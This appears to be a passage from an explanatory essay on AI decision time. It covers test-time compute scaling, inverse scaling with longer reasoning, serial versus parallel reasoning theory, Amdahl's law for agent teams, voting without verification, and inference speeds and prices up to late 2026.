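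However, the method favours long runs. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later abandoned that answer, so scores could never fall as runs got longer. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model also learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A company deciding on a merger gets no such feedback and can choose only once. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

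Many runs also ended long before they had used their full budget. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of runs on every main benchmark except TerminalBench. The model had run out of new answers in those runs, so more time alone would probably not have helped.

### One long run or ten short ones

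McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten parallel runs that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if at least one succeeded. Using ten runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench.

On the three benchmarks where models work with tools, splitting the budget across several short runs added only 3 to 6 points, and it helped only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each run ended before it had made much progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run, though the test had only 12 problems.

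These results give some support to the forecast that the most capable AI systems will decide slowly. On long tasks, the newest models in the study gained more from continuing one line of work than from starting again several times. The comparison also favours parallel runs, because it leaves out the work of recognising which run succeeded.

### What short tests miss

Newer models gained more from large token budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore hide much of the difference between two generations. In a hypothetical case, an old and a new model both solve 40% of problems with one million tokens, but with ten million the old one solves 42% and the new one 60%.

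This matters most for tests of dangerous abilities. If a developer tests whether a model can break into a network in ten minutes, then sells customers access to run it for ten hours, the test has measured a weaker system than the one on sale. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. Results at small budgets are still useful because they show what someone with little money could do.

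The budgets in the study don't convert directly into hours because they include everything the model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every turn.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In the simplest, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant mathematics or computer code, and finally a question about how many fruits it has, to which the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 80% and 90% when it reasoned at length. When the prompt included five pieces of irrelevant mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

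The written reasoning suggests that this happened because the models tried to use all the information in the question, including the irrelevant material. They sometimes considered the simple answer but then returned to the distraction. OpenAI's o3 resisted distractions better but had trouble when the question looked like a famous paradox. Its accuracy improved when extra distractions made the paradox harder to recognise, which suggests that it had been treating a trivial question as a familiar, difficult one.

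In another task, models had to predict students' grades. They tended to start with a sensible assumption about what affects grades and then, as they reasoned, shift to a factor that sounded plausible but didn't matter. Showing them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles with many connected clues, nearly every model did worse in its longer answers when it chose the length itself. But several improved when Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning. A model may write a long answer because it is already confused, in which case the length doesn't cause the errors. The counting task gives better evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, since Claude also did worse with more reasoning when the researchers set the budget.

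Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out failures, and found no such decline on ordinary arithmetic tests. The results show that longer thinking can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does so in normal use.

Longer reasoning can also make errors less predictable without making them more common. Hägele and colleagues compared a model's shorter and longer answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent, so the model was more likely to give a different wrong answer each time. The same was true of coding agents that took more actions than usual. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent, which again suggests that an unusually long answer is often a sign of trouble.

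Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model does not naturally work towards a goal and developers have to train it to do so. On this view, each further step is another chance for the model to move away from that goal.

Better training may remove some of the harm from longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's accuracy on questions about sound recordings collapsed as its reasoning got longer. Standard training on correct answers brought no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with length to 76.5%. A penalty for overthinking then raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, or a sentence or two. The result may therefore not carry over to a model that works for hours.

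### Does the same score take less time with each generation?

Epoch AI's data let us compare the first model to reach a given score with the fastest later model that did at least as well:

| Test and score | First model to reach it | Time | Fastest later model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 47% | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 18.7 s | Gemini 1.5 Flash (September 2024) | 3.2 s |
| GPQA, 76% | o1, medium effort (December 2024) | 52.9 s | Grok-3 mini, low effort (April 2025) | 23.6 s |
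| MATH Level 5, 94% | o1, medium effort (December 2024) | 39.1 s | o3-mini, medium effort (January 2025) | 11.1 s |
| OTIS Mock AIME, 73% | o1, medium effort (December 2024) | 118.6 s | o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 123.9 s |

In three of the four cases, the time fell by a factor of two to six within seven months. On the hardest mathematics test, it had not fallen by May 2025, when the data end. Epoch AI timed all the models in 2025, so the improvement probably comes more from the models than from better chips, although companies may run their older models on slower machines.

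Over the same period, the models with the highest scores became slower, even though the time needed to reach a fixed score fell. In July 2023, the best GPQA score in the data was 35%, from a model that took about 10 seconds per question. By March 2025, the best score was 84%, from a model that took 61 seconds. This is roughly what Barnett expected to happen if developers use each improvement to attempt harder problems.

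In more recent work, McFadyen and colleagues measured output tokens rather than seconds. They compared models released up to April 2026 and found that, for the tasks they could solve, newer models needed fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks. They found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The hacking exercises had one of the largest reductions in tokens, even though newer models also kept gaining accuracy there at very large token budgets.

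### How long the mathematical results of 2026 took

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and these come closer than any benchmark to the hardest thinking such systems do. Their developers have published costs more readily than running times. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted. It is hard to infer the running time from that cost, because it depends on how many streams of tokens the system produces at once. At $50 per million tokens, $2,000 buys 40 million tokens. One stream producing 100 tokens per second would take more than four and a half days to write them, while a hundred such streams could do it in 67 minutes.

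The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof, which runs from 6 October to 16 November. Those six weeks begin with a result from OpenAI and include Alpöge's own thinking, so we can't treat them as one system's decision time or compare them with other systems' running times.

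According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 autonomous OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". This was one of six unsolved problems with a $1 million prize. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that checking it by computer took another 17 hours.

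The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. A single stream at 100 tokens per second would have taken 41 years to write that many. Divided evenly among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, or an average of about 41 per second over the 88 hours. This average is only a rough guide, because not all the agents worked on the problem from the start.

Some of the work was also sequential. *Did AI Just Solve one of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes how nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. Because of their result, OpenAI moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. From then on, OpenAI's software collected promising findings from different groups and added them to the instructions for later work.

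Even with 10,000 agents, one of the most capable systems of 2026 took more than three days on its hardest problem. That is far less than the decades mathematicians had spent on it, but far more than the seconds or minutes models take on most tests. At 100 tokens per second, no single agent could have written more than about 32 million tokens in that time. Whether 100,000 agents would have finished sooner depends on how much of the reasoning had to happen in sequence.

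## Which problems need many steps in sequence

Renting more chips can shorten a decision only if the reasoning behind it can be split into parts that run at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain why some problems can be split this way and others can't. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on other blanks, so the solver has to work them out in order.

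Suppose a pile of easy puzzles takes 500 independent deductions, and a single hard puzzle takes 500 deductions that each depend on the one before. At ten seconds per deduction, one person needs about 83 minutes for either. With 500 people, the pile takes ten seconds, but the hard puzzle still takes 83 minutes.

Liu and colleagues propose that many important problems, including mathematical reasoning, planning and physical simulation, are like the hard puzzle. If they are right, more parallel computation would not be enough to solve these problems, and AI systems would need to take more steps in sequence. That would set a high minimum for the number of steps in the identity for decision time.

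### Sorting problems by depth

Computer scientists model parallel work as circuits made of layers of simple gates. A gate takes some yes-or-no inputs and gives one output, for example "yes" if more than half of its inputs are "yes". All the gates in a layer work at once, so the number of layers measures time and the number of gates measures hardware. Computer scientists study how fast these two numbers grow with the size of the problem, *N*.

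The class TC0 contains problems that need only a fixed number of layers, however large *N* gets, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of *N*. Checking whether a majority of a million voters said yes is one example, because a single gate can do it.

Other problems need a few more layers as they grow. If we shuffle five cards 64 times and record each shuffle, we can work out the final order in six rounds. The first round combines the shuffles in pairs to leave 32, the second combines those to leave 16, and so on until one combined shuffle is left. A million shuffles would take 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if the number of layers grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of *N*, and as inherently serial if it has to grow faster than that.

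The class P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input size *N*. The P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to speed up with parallel hardware, since a fast parallel method for any one of them would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is working out a circuit's output from its diagram and inputs. Each gate is easy to compute once its inputs are known, but nobody has found a general way to compute later gates without first computing the ones that feed into them.

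Sudoku is only an illustration, because the total work needed by every known general method grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Liu and colleagues accept that their hypothesis applies less to such problems, where the amount of work is a bigger obstacle than the need to do it in sequence.

### Why a chain of thought adds depth

A large language model might have 96 layers. It uses the same 96 layers on a question of 100 tokens as on one of 10,000, but does more work in each layer for the longer one. Earlier mathematical results, which Liu and colleagues build on, show that if such a network calculates with limited precision, a single pass through it can solve only problems in TC0.

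When the model writes a chain of thought, it feeds each new token back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a 96-layer model that processes 32,768 tokens of existing text in 96 sequential steps. Writing the same number of tokens takes 96 × 32,768 steps, more than three million. If the chain's length can grow as some power of *N*, the model can in principle solve every problem in P. Looping through the same layers also adds depth, but it leaves no text to read.

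Diffusion models, which developers use mostly for images and video but also for text, start with random noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that these rounds add very little depth, even though they happen in order. If a diffusion model built on a TC0 network can solve a problem with high probability, even with unlimited rounds, then the problem is itself in TC0, because a fixed number of rounds already brings the output close to its final form. This fits what other researchers have seen in practice. One image generator stopped improving at about 300 rounds, and one language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

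The theorem assumes that the network is good at removing noise and that the range of possible outputs does not become much more complex as the problem grows. It might therefore not apply to a diffusion model that wrote longer worked solutions to longer problems.

### What is proved about decisions

Liu and colleagues also construct a game in which the player sees two circuits, chooses one, and then selects gates from it. The reward is the depth of the deepest gate selected, but it falls to zero if any selected gate outputs "no". To choose the right circuit, the player has to know the depth of the deepest gate that outputs "yes" in each. If P-complete problems do resist parallel speed-up, every fast parallel method will earn less than 1% of the best possible reward in some version of this game. Accepting a roughly right answer therefore doesn't always avoid the need for sequential work.

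Few companies face decisions like this one, however, and the claims in the paper differ a good deal in how firmly they are established:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass of a fixed-depth network can only solve problems in TC0 | Proved, for limited numerical precision |
| A long enough chain of thought extends this to every problem in P | Proved |
| Diffusion rounds do not add useful depth | Proved, under the assumptions above |
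| Some problems in P have no fast parallel solution | Widely believed, but unproved |
| Some decisions need sequential work even for an approximate answer | Proved if the previous claim is true |
| Real mathematics, planning and strategy are inherently serial | Conjecture |

The conjecture could fail even if everything above it in the table is true. These theorems concern the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people meet in practice may be much easier to split up. The theorems also describe how the number of steps grows, not how long those steps take. A problem that needs 10,000 steps in sequence takes under two minutes at 100 steps per second.

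### Shortcuts and approximate answers

A system can sometimes learn to skip steps that a beginner has to take one at a time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) tested networks on a task much like the one with shuffled cards, in which they had to combine 64 elements in order. A looped network got every answer right with six passes, the same number of rounds it would take to combine the elements in pairs. A network that wrote a chain of thought did no better than chance with 16 steps and needed 32. So a long chain of thought doesn't show that a problem needs many steps in sequence, because the model may be taking far more than necessary.

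Learning can't fully replace thinking at the time of a decision. Liu and colleagues cite data on the board game Hex, in which programs at every level of training played better when they searched more positions during the game. Only programs that searched achieved perfect play. But a program can do part of this search in parallel, so the result is better evidence that more thinking helps than that the thinking must happen in sequence.

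We may also be able to ask an easier question. Liu and colleagues point out that computers can quickly tell whether a number is prime, while factoring it remains hard. Similarly, a company choosing between two factory sites only needs to know which is better, not exactly how much profit each would make.

A third way to save time is to split up a single chain of thought. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) did this with a driving model that fills in a fixed template, generating independent fields at the same time. Generation time rose linearly with the length of the longest chain of dependent tokens, and the total number of tokens had no comparable effect.

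Ordinary reasoning has no such template, and the gains from splitting it have been smaller. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to split its reasoning into threads whenever parts of a mathematics problem were independent. Its average accuracy over six tests was 71.9%, almost the same as the 72.2% of a comparable sequential model. On the tests for which they report speed-ups, the longest chain shrank by a factor of 1.14 to 1.53, so ten minutes of reasoning would take between six and a half and nine. Larger gains are probably possible, because they started from reasoning that a model had written in sequence and allowed only one level of splitting.

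*ParaThinker* (2025) is more favourable to parallel work. It trained a small model to follow several lines of reasoning at once and then combine them. On a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 34.8% with two lines to 48.1% with eight, and the model took hardly any longer.

### Amdahl's law

How much time parallel work can save depends on how much of the job has to happen in sequence. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl set out the limit in 1967. If a fraction *f* of the work is sequential and *n* workers share the rest equally, then

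speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/*f*:

| Sequential share of the work | 10 workers | 100 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If 10% of a 100-hour job must be done in sequence, the job takes at least ten hours, however many processors share the rest. With a hundred processors it takes about 11 hours, and adding more can save less than one further hour.

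The 10,000 agents took 88 hours over the Navier–Stokes problem, but OpenAI has not said how much of that time went on sequential work. If half of it did, ten times as many agents would have needed about 48 hours, because the 44 sequential hours would have stayed the same and the other 44 would have fallen to 4.4.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had to complete 20 small programming tasks, and the researchers varied how many of these depended on one another. With five agents, the law allows a speed-up of at most 3.6 times when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 times when half is, and 1.2 times when 20% is. The teams' actual speed-ups also shrank as the work became more sequential, and on the most sequential work they gained almost nothing. Even on the most parallel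 work, the typical speed-up was 2.2 times, significantly below the limit, although one of the three models came close to it.

### Why teams of agents fall short of the limit

Amdahl's law doesn't account for the extra effort of sharing a job among workers. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes one source of that effort in teams of AI agents. Each agent in a team has to discover the task's conventions and assumptions for itself before it can do anything useful, whereas a single agent has to learn them only once. A team can therefore be slower than one agent working alone.

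Anthropic's engineers ran into another problem when they had teams of Claude agents work on getting software to compile, or turn from source code into a program that runs. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, was "one giant task", so the agents all reached the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes.

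Larger teams also use more computation. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), total token use on web development tasks kept growing with team size, while tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams. Token counts measure computation rather than time, so a company in a hurry might still prefer a larger team.

Companies can also use extra agents to do a bigger job in the same time, instead of finishing the same job sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson made this point about parallel computers in 1988. Barnett similarly expects people to use extra computing power to improve quality. If they do, adding agents would do little to shorten decisions.

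### One long chain or many short ones

Some researchers have compared sequential and parallel work given the same amount of computation. Sequential work usually did better, but how much better depended heavily on the task and the rules of the comparison.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study a task in which a model has to work out which points in a network are connected. Assuming a standard conjecture of complexity theory, they prove that one long chain of thought can always solve the task, whereas a vote among a great many very short chains does hardly better than a coin toss.

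In a simplified version of the problem, each step looks up the neighbours of one point. In one example, there are two separate paths of length 100, with the points labelled at random, and the solver must find which of two endpoints is on the same path as the starting point. A solver can be certain after 99 steps. With 49 steps or fewer, it is right exactly half the time, and so is a vote among a million such attempts. In networks with many forks, attempts that are somewhat too short do slightly better than chance, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of forks. Tests on a small purpose-built model and a much larger reasoning model showed a similar pattern, with many more attempts needed to make up for a slightly shorter chain of steps.

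*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared three, six or nine independent attempts at ordinary test questions with the same number of attempts in sequence, each building on the last. The sequential attempts were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme comparison, a large Chinese model solved 76.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

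The rules of the comparison probably explain much of that gap. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is short for such problems, and only sequential attempts could continue from where an unfinished one had stopped. On science questions, the advantage was often only one to three percentage points. The comparison also counted tokens rather than computation, and a token late in a long chain takes more computation than an early one because the model has to take all the earlier text into account.

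The sequential method is slower too. At 100 tokens per second, six full attempts take about four minutes in sequence and 41 seconds in parallel. *UniT* (2026) found the same tradeoff with a model that makes pictures. Refining one picture through four versions gave results as good as choosing the best of ten separate pictures, with less than half the work. But making ten separate pictures could take less time, because a system can make them at once.

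The total token budget at which ten short runs begin to outperform one long run varies widely between tasks. McFadyen and colleagues put it at about 23,000 tokens for medical conversations, 9 to 10 million for advanced mathematics, and 23 to 30 million for software engineering.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task, again with equal computation. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move had to fit with the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The agents in a team had to split a fixed number of tokens and use some of them for messages to each other, which left fewer for planning.

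Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that more capable systems may gain less from teamwork on any given task, which fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models benefit less from parallel runs. But the statistical model behind Kim and colleagues' finding explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, and the threshold could easily change with better ways of organising a team.

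### When a system can tell which attempt is right

Parallel attempts are most useful when answers are easy to check. A programmer can run 100 versions of a program against a set of tests and keep one that passes. No such test exists for choosing between two corporate strategies, so a system that has produced 100 recommendations still has to decide which to follow.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* measured how much results depend on the method of choosing among several programs. Five models each wrote three programs for each of 100 problems, which gave 500 choices. Choosing the program that passed the most sample tests gave 453 correct answers. Having the same model read its three programs and pick one gave 376. Most of that gap arose because the model often failed to name a program. Keeping the first available program in those cases would have raised the total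 to 437.

The same study included tasks in which an agent operates apps and can't undo its actions. The agent could therefore compare several plans but carry out only one, like a company planning a merger. The most successful of the five low-cost models completed 48.7% of these tasks without comparing plans, 51.2% when it chose between two plans, and 50.6% when it chose among four. With 160 tasks and one run of each, those differences could easily be due to chance.

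Voting is a common substitute for a checker, but it works poorly if the voters share misconceptions. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on five sets of questions whose answers are hard to check. Polling a model many times, using up to 25 times the compute of a single answer, did not consistently improve accuracy. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* reports the same problem with questions about future events, where models often agree on wrong answers.

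*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much a good checker could improve accuracy. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote among the models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Of the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong answer.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the value of extra voters. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of γ, then *n* voters are worth

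*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten, and adding more makes almost no difference. If a shared mistake makes most of the voters wrong on some question, more votes only make the wrong answer more certain.

So a thousand copies of a system thinking for a few seconds each are unlikely to match an hour of careful thought on a question of strategy. Running agents in parallel can still save time on parts of the work. Separate agents could check a merger target's contracts, accounts and patents at the same time, which resembles the financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study. But weighing what they find is hard to divide among agents.

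### Waiting for experiments and people

Experiments can also run in sequence or in parallel. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a new material fails, within a range of 1,024 degrees, and each test takes a day. If it tests the midpoint of the range, then the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on, it can find the answer to within one degree in ten days. With 31 ovens, it can finish in two days by dividing the range into 32 parts on the first day and dividing the right part into 32 on the second. With 1,023 ovens, it needs only one day. Parallel tests can replace sequential ones here, but the number of ovens needed rises rapidly as the number of days falls.

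This works because the laboratory knows all the possible temperatures in advance. If the first test might show that the material needs a different ingredient, nobody can plan the second test until the first has finished.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to projects that have to wait for people. In its model, AI agents share the routine parts of a project, while a person has to think through whatever is new. If a 20-hour project includes two hours of such thinking, it will take at least two hours, however many agents work on it. The simulations show what follows from this assumption, but don't test whether real projects work this way. The sequential share would shrink if people came to trust AI systems with the new parts.

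In *Second Thought* (2026), agents continue to reason in several directions while they act and wait for results. The identity for decision time adds thinking and waiting together, so it overstates the total when the two overlap. In the payments example, a complete overlap of writing and testing would save five of the thirty minutes. It would not shorten the wait for the colleague's approval, because the agent had already finished its work by then.

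## How fast each step can run

A chain of 10,000 dependent steps could take seconds or minutes, depending on the machine. Erdil's January 2024 estimate for a large language model shows what takes up that time.

### The estimate of 50 tokens per second

The calculation in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* has two parts. On an A100 chip, a matrix multiplication that makes good use of the hardware takes at least about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order, so every token needs about 200 of them:

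200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

The chip's clock ticks about 1.4 billion times per second, so one of these multiplications lasts about 141,000 ticks. A circuit can complete only its simplest operation in one tick. Fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. A large multiplication also involves billions of operations that have to share the same circuits.

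The 100 microseconds reflects the need to use chips efficiently more than it reflects physical limits. A very small multiplication takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, so 200 of them could take as little as 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second. But most of the chip would sit idle, and engineers would have to split the model into tiny pieces without adding any delay.

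### Memory, communication and layers

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) replaced this rough estimate with a detailed model. To write a token, a chip has to read the language model's weights, the numbers set in training, from memory. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes 21 milliseconds per token, or 47 tokens per second, on one chip. The arithmetic for one user takes about a three-hundredth of that time, so around 300 users can share each reading of the weights and still get tokens as quickly as one user would alone.

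A company can shorten the reading time by spreading the weights over more chips. However, the chips then have to combine their results after every multiplication, about four times per layer, and this takes longer when more chips take part. For Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers and two-byte weights, the simplest version of Erdil's formula is

time per token = 320 × 2 µs × (√*n* − 1) + 140 GB / (*n* × 3.3 TB per second)

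where *n* is the number of chips. It gives:

| Chips | Reading weights | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

Adding chips beyond 26 makes the AI model slower. In Erdil's fuller model, which also includes the fixed delay in starting each operation, the maximum speed is about 150 tokens per second, even with one-byte weights. On the two previous generations of Nvidia chips, the maximums were 132 and 105. At a given cost per token, each new generation raised speed by only about 25%.

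Models have also grown, and speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights. If a model with 8 billion weights runs at 400 tokens per second, one with 405 billion runs at about 56. A 25% speed gain from new chips offsets a 56% increase in model size. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them does, because each new layer adds more rounds of communication.

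Each new token also takes longer to generate as a chain of thought grows, because the chips must reread stored results for all the earlier text. In Mistral Large 2, these results take up about 360 kilobytes per token, so after 100,000 tokens the chips read 36 gigabytes per user for each new token. The model's weights take up 244 gigabytes, so when the chips serve seven or more such users at once, the stored results take longer to read than the weights. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the stored results to about a sixth of that size, but this requires more arithmetic.

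### Why faster service costs more

Chips exchange more data when more users share the machine. A company that wants faster tokens therefore has to put fewer users on it, and each user pays a larger share of the machine's cost.

In Erdil's model, an efficient setup for Llama 3.1 405B serves 58 users on eight H100s at 61 tokens per second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving a single user. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $219 per million tokens, so doubling the speed multiplies the cost per token by about 170, though smaller gains in speed are much cheaper.

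This weakens the suggestion that an owner could make each copy of a system 25 times faster by giving up four fifths of the system's total output. Erdil explains that roughly this trade would be possible if chips could exchange results instantly, because eight times as many chips would then run a model four times as fast at only twice the cost per token. On ordinary hardware, delays between chips prevent this.

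### Ways to go faster

In one method, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The pass takes about as long as writing one token, because the chips still read the large model's weights only once. The software accepts or rejects each drafted token by comparing the two models' probabilities for it. At the first rejection, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft. The resulting text follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so quality does not fall.

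If each token passes with probability *a*, a draft of *g* tokens yields on average

(1 − *a*^*g*) / (1 − *a*)

tokens. Suppose the large model takes 20 milliseconds per pass, the small one takes 2, and the draft has five tokens. A round lasts 30 milliseconds. If 80% of tokens pass, it yields 3.4 tokens, and the speed rises from 50 to 112 tokens per second. If only half pass, the speed is 65. Erdil found pass rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. The gain is probably smallest where the large model's next token is hardest to guess, which may include the most original parts of an argument.

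Sparse models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their weights for each token. Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, which is sparse, can reach 215 tokens per second, compared with 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller but dense. This advantage shrinks when many people share a machine, because their tokens need different groups of weights, called experts. If each token uses one sixteenth of the experts, the machine must read 6% of them from memory to produce a token for one user, but about 87% to produce a token for each of 32 users.

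Some chipmakers keep the weights in memory on the chip. Groq's chips read their memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 does, but each holds only 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B with two-byte weights would need about 600 of them. Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips, because faster memory doesn't shorten the delays between chips.

Cerebras reduces those delays by making one processor out of a whole silicon wafer. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (August 2025) reported about 3,000 tokens per second for a model with 120 billion weights. VentureBeat (2026) reported that a Chinese model with a trillion weights ran at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times as fast as on the best service using ordinary AI chips. The larger model has about eight times as many weights and ran at about a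 third of the speed, which is close to the square-root rule. However, both models are sparse, and Erdil derived the rule for dense ones.

Such speed may also be starting to require less power. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary chips process the user's text in parallel and the wafers only write the answer. Cerebras says this produces five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed.

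A chip built for a single model could in principle run much faster still. But the engineer who described such a chip in a comment on Erdil's post expected at least five to ten changes in the basic design of AI systems, each making existing hardware obsolete. Individual models change even more often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Designing and manufacturing a chip takes far longer than that.

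### Speeds and prices in late 2026

After nearly three years of new chips and methods, the standard speed of the leading models was still close to Erdil's 50 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* measured 45 to 49, depending on the effort setting, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* measured 55 to 69. Companies seem to have used much of the progress to run larger models or serve more users per chip, though we can't be sure because they don't publish their models' sizes.

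Customers can now pay for more speed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same speed increase for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Stay updated on Ultrafast mode* describes a third service level for Sol that runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Capacity is limited, and OpenAI chooses which customers get access.

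For a deliberation of 200,000 tokens in one stream, these speeds and prices imply:

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Time | Price of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 54 | 62 minutes | $4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | up to 134 | 25 minutes | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 4.4 minutes | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45 | 74 minutes | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast | up to 113 | 30 minutes | $20 |
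| Claude Fable 5.2, standard | 62 | 54 minutes | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | up to 155 | 22 minutes | $16 |

Some of these speeds are estimates. Sol's standard speed is a fourteenth of 750, the figures for Fable 5.2 are based on the measured speed of Fable 5.1, and the fast row for Astra assumes the same 2.5-fold gain as for Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the price of Sol's standard service, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the price of Astra's. Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, so it would have to spread this deliberation over two responses.

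Fast modes don't always reach their advertised speed. OpenAI guarantees only 80 tokens per second for Sol's fast mode, and at that speed the deliberation would take 42 minutes. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that the fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had slowed from over 100 tokens per second to about 70, while the standard service ran at about 40.

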